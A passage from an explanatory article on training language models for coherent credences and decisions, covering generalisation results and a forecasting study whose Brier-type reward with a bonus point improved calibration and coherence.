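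Training without written reasoning reduced both errors on every group of test questions. The improvement in decisions carried over well to new subjects, such as from finance to medicine, but less well to new ways of presenting the costs. When training left out a whole class of presentations, such as bets and trades, between 16% and 43% of decisions still contradicted the stated credence. The improvement in the stability of credences carried over less well to new subjects than to new presentations.

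Models trained to write out the calculation made the most consistent decisions overall. The three most capable models contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar presentations. But on unfamiliar presentations, three of the six models did worse than they had before training with only a prompt to reason step by step.

In another test, half of the questions left out one or both of the costs, so that no decision was justified. The models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in 11% to 43% of cases without training or written reasoning, and in 85% to 99.7% after training. A model can therefore learn to withhold a decision while still stating a credence. Measures based on distance from 0.5 don't capture this useful kind of indecision.

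### Forecasting rewards

Models can also become more coherent without being trained for coherence. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. The model had to give an answer and the probability q that the answer was right. The reward was 2 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one.

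The reward is a Brier-type score plus one point for a correct answer. A forecaster whose answer is right with probability r maximizes its expected reward by reporting r. Under the Brier-type score alone, an honest report earns an expected reward of r², so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01, barely more than answering "Unknown" with a probability of 0. The extra point raises this to 0.11. Models trained without the extra point answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, compared with 4% for those trained with it. Models rewarded only for accuracy were poorly calibrated.

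The reward scores each question separately, without comparing answers to related questions. Even so, the trained model was more coherent on the checks developed by Paleka and colleagues, which covered events up to 2028. Chandak and colleagues report improvements of 44% on the measure based on guaranteed profit and 19% on the one based on a statistical test. A proper score could improve coherence because the credences that score best on each question are also coherent with each other.
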